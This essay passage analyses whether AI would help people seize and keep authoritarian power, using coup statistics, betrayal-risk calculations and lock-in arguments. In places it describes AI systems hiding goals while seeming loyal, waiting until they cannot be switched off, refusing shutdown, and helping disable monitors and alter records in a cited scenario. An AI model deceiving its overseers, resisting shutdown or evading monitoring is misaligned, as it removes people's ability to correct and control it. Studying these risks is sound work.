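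Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, later described these arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a model that a Chinese social media company used, and examined how well AI could learn to censor from such data. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI became less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been. People who censor themselves don't write the sentences that the software needs to learn from. More of the same data hardly helped, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved accuracy significantly.

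*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) points out that data from democracies can be valuable for repressive AI elsewhere, which gives a dictatorship a way round part of its data problem. Current language models were also trained on far more uncensored text than Yang's censorship software was, so they may recognise dissent that it would have missed. They still can't read opinions that nobody has written down, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) still lists the data problem among the inherent limits of AI censorship in China.

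In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts agreed that a government that monitors people with machines relies less on human informants, who may have interests of their own. But she thought that models trained on censored data could fail badly in a crisis, when people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves. Her colleague Jennifer Pan did not know whether AI would make information easier to sort, since AI also produces much more of it. Pan had once asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation when Mao came up. A ruler could presumably get a version without that restriction.

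A commenter on Farrell's post doubted that any of this matters much for a regime's survival, because China's government has lasted since 1949 on reports from local officials and informers. That is a fair objection to predictions of collapse, but it is less reassuring to someone planning a single attempt to seize power, who can't recover from a large mistake as an established party can.

AI seems likely to help a ruler most when his officials lie about things that leave other traces. A governor who invents a harvest would also have to fake the lorry trips, fuel use and warehouse receipts that go with it, and a model could compare them all. AI will help less with beliefs that people keep to themselves. Someone plotting in a democracy can draw on a free press and honest opinion polls, but he can't learn from them whether a garrison commander would stand aside, and officers have good reason not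 to discuss that where they might be recorded.

### Relying on the adviser less

A ruler could consult several models. If each independently misses a fatal flaw in a plan 20 percent of the time, three will all miss it only 0.8 percent of the time, so each can be much less reliable than a single adviser would have to be. The gain is smaller if the models make the same errors, as models from different companies often do. Consulting more models also produces more false alarms. If each of the three independently objects to a fifth of sound plans and the ruler drops any plan that draws an objection, he will drop almost half of his sound plans.

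Metaculus's results suggest that a few good advisers are better than one or a crowd. In spring 2026, the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. But consulting several companies' models makes a plot harder to keep secret, since each company may keep records of what the plotter asked. If his opponents can buy the same advice, he also loses any advantage from exclusive access.

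He could instead use AI only for analysis that a person can check, such as finding a clause in a constitution or counting likely votes in a legislature. Task obedience is then nearly enough, because checking can catch mistakes. He would mostly lose speed and ingenuity. A forecaster who works with an AI company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. If the ruler's staff spend a week checking each half-hour's work, the ruler gains little. If they check only samples, they may miss the one false assumption on which the plan depends. He also can't use any plan too clever for his staff to follow, which may be the kind that only a superhuman adviser could supply.

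The AI can be least reliable if humans do all the planning and it only carries out specific jobs. But the ruler then gives up the AI's strategic advantage and goes back to human advisers, who may flatter him or report him. Human advisers do have an incentive that an AI may lack. They expect to go to prison with him if the plan fails, so they have some reason to point out its flaws, provided they fear prison more than they fear him.

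### When the plan is obvious

Supporters of the modest view can answer that some routes to power need no ingenious plan. Davidson's president, who openly has the army's robots built to obey him, already knows what to do with them. This answer is strongest for a leader who holds office, has legal authority over the forces and can proceed one step at a time. If he ignores a ruling and the court backs down, he sees the result himself and doesn't have to take an adviser's word for it.

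It is much weaker for the head of an AI company, who has no army. In the AI Futures Project's story, he relies on Agent-3 to work out which monitors to disable and which records to change, and he can't judge whether its answers are right. Davidson thinks a leader with exclusive access to powerful AI but no loyal machines would most obviously use the AI to find out how to get them. Such a leader needs excellent advice at the start and much less once the machines are in place.

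An obvious plan can still rest on a bad forecast. President Yoon's plan to send soldiers to South Korea's National Assembly in 2024 was obvious, but the attempt collapsed within hours, partly because so many of the soldiers were reluctant to act. An adviser who had warned him of their reluctance would have been more useful than one with a cleverer plan.

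## Why holding power tests obedience differently from seizing it

President Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours. If it had succeeded, he would have needed soldiers and officials to obey him for years afterwards. People who stage a coup face active resistance, but their forces have to stay loyal only until their opponents give up. A ruler in office faces fewer emergencies, but his guards could turn against him on any of thousands of days.

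### Who removes dictators

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election or handed over to a regular successor. In the 303 cases where Svolik could establish how the leader fell, regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

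Svolik calls any forced removal of a ruler by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts. Even an uprising may depend on whether the ruler's forces obey. In December 1989, a rally that Romania's government had organised turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and he was under arrest within three days.

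Other data show insiders removing a smaller share of autocrats in recent decades. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, note that military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 percent when they wrote. They extended Svolik's data to 2012 and, according to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, found that the share of autocrats who lost office through revolt rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War and reached a quarter in 2010–12. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* adds that coups fell from as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s to under 10 percent. These percentages seem to include peaceful departures, so they can't be compared directly with Svolik's.

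Powell replied on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, using the wider list of coups he and Thyne had compiled. By that count, coups had become less common, but they had made up a steady share of leadership changes in autocracies since the Cold War, still slightly more than revolts did. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites another dataset, in which coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015.

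All these figures describe rulers who fell, so they help to show whom a ruler should fear, but not how likely he is to fall in a given year.

A ruler who replaced his generals and ministers with loyal AI would get rid of the people who most often overthrow dictators. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten to remove them, from established autocrats, who have taken so much power that no ally can. Few rulers become established, because they have to win several confrontations with allies who might stop them. Those who do tend to lose office in some way other than removal by their allies. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke.

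Loyal AI might let many more rulers reach that position. But if the AI controls the weapons and has goals of its own, the ruler has replaced many allies with one strong enough to remove him. No independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, as Svolik points out, and none could enforce one between a dictator and his AI.

### Fifty years at 1 percent

Suppose an automated army has a constant 1 percent chance each year of successfully betraying the ruler. His chance of still being in power after 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If the yearly risk is 5 percent, it falls to about 8 percent. To have a 90 percent chance, he would need to cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 475.

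Many plotters would accept a 5 percent chance of betrayal on the night of a coup, and one who faced prison anyway would accept a much higher chance. But a ruler who runs the same 5 percent risk every year has only an even chance of lasting between 13 and 14 years. That might satisfy a ruler of 75, but a 40-year-old who hopes to found a dynasty would need a lower yearly risk.

The ruler would also compare the AI with the people it replaced. If his generals had a 4 percent chance of removing him each year and the AI had a 2 percent chance, the switch would raise his chance of ruling for 20 years from 44 to 67 percent. So an AI that is more reliable than human followers, which is all the modest view requires, can help a ruler stay in power as well as take it. With a 2 percent risk each year, though, he would still have only a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

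### Whether the risk stays the same

The risks human rulers face have changed over their time in power. Georgia Tech (2020) describes a study in which Joseph Saleh, who teaches aerospace engineering there, applied the statistics of mechanical failure to Roman emperors. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How long does a Roman emperor last for?* (2023), emperors ran a high risk of violent death in their first year, and the risk rose again after 12 years. Many machine parts follow this pattern, which engineers call a bathtub curve. For more recent leaders, *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) estimates the risks of coup and revolution partly from the leader's health, so the danger changes as he ages or falls ill.

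With AI, the risk might fall, because the ruler can now openly order a whole institute of engineers to examine the system, test it for years and retrain it, which he could not do while plotting. If the risk started at 5 percent a year and halved every five years, he would have about a 68 percent chance of lasting 10 years and a 60 percent chance of lasting 50, so most of the danger would come in the first decade.

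But the risk might also rise, because the AI's loyalty has to survive every change of model. If the ruler replaced his systems four times a year, and each replacement had a 99 percent chance of preserving their loyalty, the chance that it survived 50 years would be about 13 percent. If he refused to upgrade, foreign rivals would have better AI. Newer systems would also be more capable, so a later one with hidden goals might be able to achieve them when an earlier one could not. By then, the officers who could have stopped it might have retired and been replaced by machines.

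If the risk started at 1 percent a year and doubled every 10 years, the ruler would have a 74 percent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 62 percent in the example where the risk fell. But his chance of lasting 50 years would be only 4 percent. After 20 quiet years, he could infer almost nothing from his survival about whether the risk had been falling or rising.

The risk of betrayal by an AI system may also be set during training rather than arise anew each year. A human guard may turn against a ruler because of something that happened that year, such as a missed promotion. An AI system might have had the wrong goals since its training and be waiting until nobody can switch it off. In that case it was going to betray the ruler from the start, and its years of obedience are no evidence of loyalty.

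### A successful coup and a short reign

Davidson argues that unnoticed misalignment would not prevent a coup but might cause the new ruler to lose power later. His argument depends on this difference between taking power and keeping it. He told AXRP that people who worry about misalignment mostly worry about this case, in which AI seems aligned but isn't.

A coup like this works only if the misaligned system goes along with it. The system might have good reason to, since the coup would remove many of the people who could restrain it. But it might also seize what it could during the fighting, or try to win the lawful government's trust by exposing the plot. A system with strange goals but no long-term plan might stop doing its assigned work.

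Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the AI is loyal, a disloyal AI would go along with the coup 80 percent of the time, and a coup with the AI's help succeeds 90 percent of the time. The coup then has an 83 percent chance of success, but the plotter has only a 54 percent chance of winning with a loyal AI. There is a 29 percent chance that he wins with a disloyal AI, which may later overthrow him.

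A plotter can therefore stage a coup without aligned AI, but needs aligned AI to keep the country afterwards, at least if AI controls the weapons. The demanding view is thus more convincing about staying in power than about taking it, and the need for alignment protects the public only by deterring plotters who think that far ahead.

Some people might even welcome the ruler's removal by an AI. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, suggests that future AI systems may plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. Someone who has seized a country is probably worse than a randomly selected person, but an AI that has spent years deceiving the ruler may also be much worse than the average AI system.

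Whether such a case counts as a human or an AI takeover is partly a matter of definition, as Finnveden said of a leader whom AI systems keep in power because he is useful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI takeover separately from human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence". On that wording, a president whose AI only seems loyal never achieves a human takeover, because he never controls the AI. One test is whether the AI would shut itself down if he ordered it to. If it would refuse, he was never in charge, even if he dies in office without giving the order. The label makes no difference to the people he harms in the meantime, such as the journalists he jails.

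### A regime that could outlast its founder

If the AI really is aligned, a regime might last far longer than any in history. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make "lock-in" possible, meaning that some important feature of the future, such as the values of those in power, would become very unlikely ever to change. They argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though they don't claim that this is likely.

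Past regimes have ended because of foreign intervention, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that favoured other values, and rebellion. Ageing may have mattered less than one would expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when it was cited, suggested that the average dictator would be in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Replacing human supporters with aligned AI would prevent rebellions in which soldiers overthrow the regime or stand by while others do.

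The regime would first have to preserve its goals. It could store an AI system that had learned those goals in detail, instead of relying on a written constitution, and keep copies in many places. Digital error correction would make accidental changes to the copies extremely rare.

A harder problem is that a system's goals might shift as it learned about a changing world. The regime could often reset its systems to an earlier, tested state, and have fresh copies supervise long-running ones. When an unfamiliar question came up, it could start the original version and ask what to do. It could also put decisions to a vote among copies with different experiences. If each of five copies had an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them had drifted would be less than 1 percent.

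The regime would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. In 2022, it cost around $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use. The authors expect the price to fall so far that a regime could afford to assign an AI to watch each person constantly, though they doubt it would need to.

They consider the parts about storing goals and resisting attack solid, but are less certain that AI can be aligned and stay aligned. They think a dominant regime would have an easier alignment problem than a company in a race, because it could make do with AI of roughly human ability, ban competing systems and spend enormous sums examining its own. If alignment failed, they would expect misaligned AI to rule rather than ordinary politics to return.

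But resets and votes protect whatever goals the original system had. If training gave it a hidden goal, every reset would restore that goal and every copy would vote for it. The regime might last just as long, but it would not do what its founder wanted.

The argument also assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, and the claim about millions of years applies if most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution. Someone who takes over a single country still has foreign rivals and can't ban their research. If he freezes his own AI to keep it loyal, they may overtake him.

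For a regime to have even odds of lasting a million years, its chance of falling in an average year could be no more than about 1 in 1.4 million. A yearly risk of 1 percent is more than 10,000 times too high. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a regime would not need such stability at the start. It might make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to work out how to last for centuries. A ruler could do the same if their risk was falling quickly enough.

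### Why holding power may be the easier part

Davidson told AXRP that he finds it easy to imagine such rulers lasting. Many people want power, AI may put some of them in a position to take it, and then "they just hang onto control". The coordination problem that lets a minority win a coup also protects the winner. Under an established regime, someone who hates the government expects others to arrest him if he resists. They usually would, because they expect trouble themselves if they don't. Even when most people oppose the government, they can't safely meet to find that out.

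The work also becomes more routine, and there is time to test models and correct mistakes, which isn't possible in a coup that has to succeed in one night. A robot that guards the same building every day meets few new situations. Officials can find a mistake in one province and correct it in all the others, and the ruler can try out a new model on parking fines before he lets it run a prison.

Human rulers have found it harder to run a country without its people's cooperation than to seize power. Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied. AI that could replace dissatisfied workers would remove that pressure, even if it made many mistakes, as long as the economy kept going.

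These advantages help a ruler against mistakes and opponents outside the regime, but much less against betrayal by those closest to him. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 even though he faced no organised opposition among the Soviet public and had a vast bureaucracy doing routine work.

A ruler might try to avoid this by giving AI only clerical work and leaving people in control of the weapons and the power to switch it off. Task obedience could then be enough for as long as he ruled. But he would still depend on his generals, and would probably need rival forces to keep them in check. If he caught some generals plotting, he would be tempted to give their weapons to the AI, and would then need it to stay loyal until he died.
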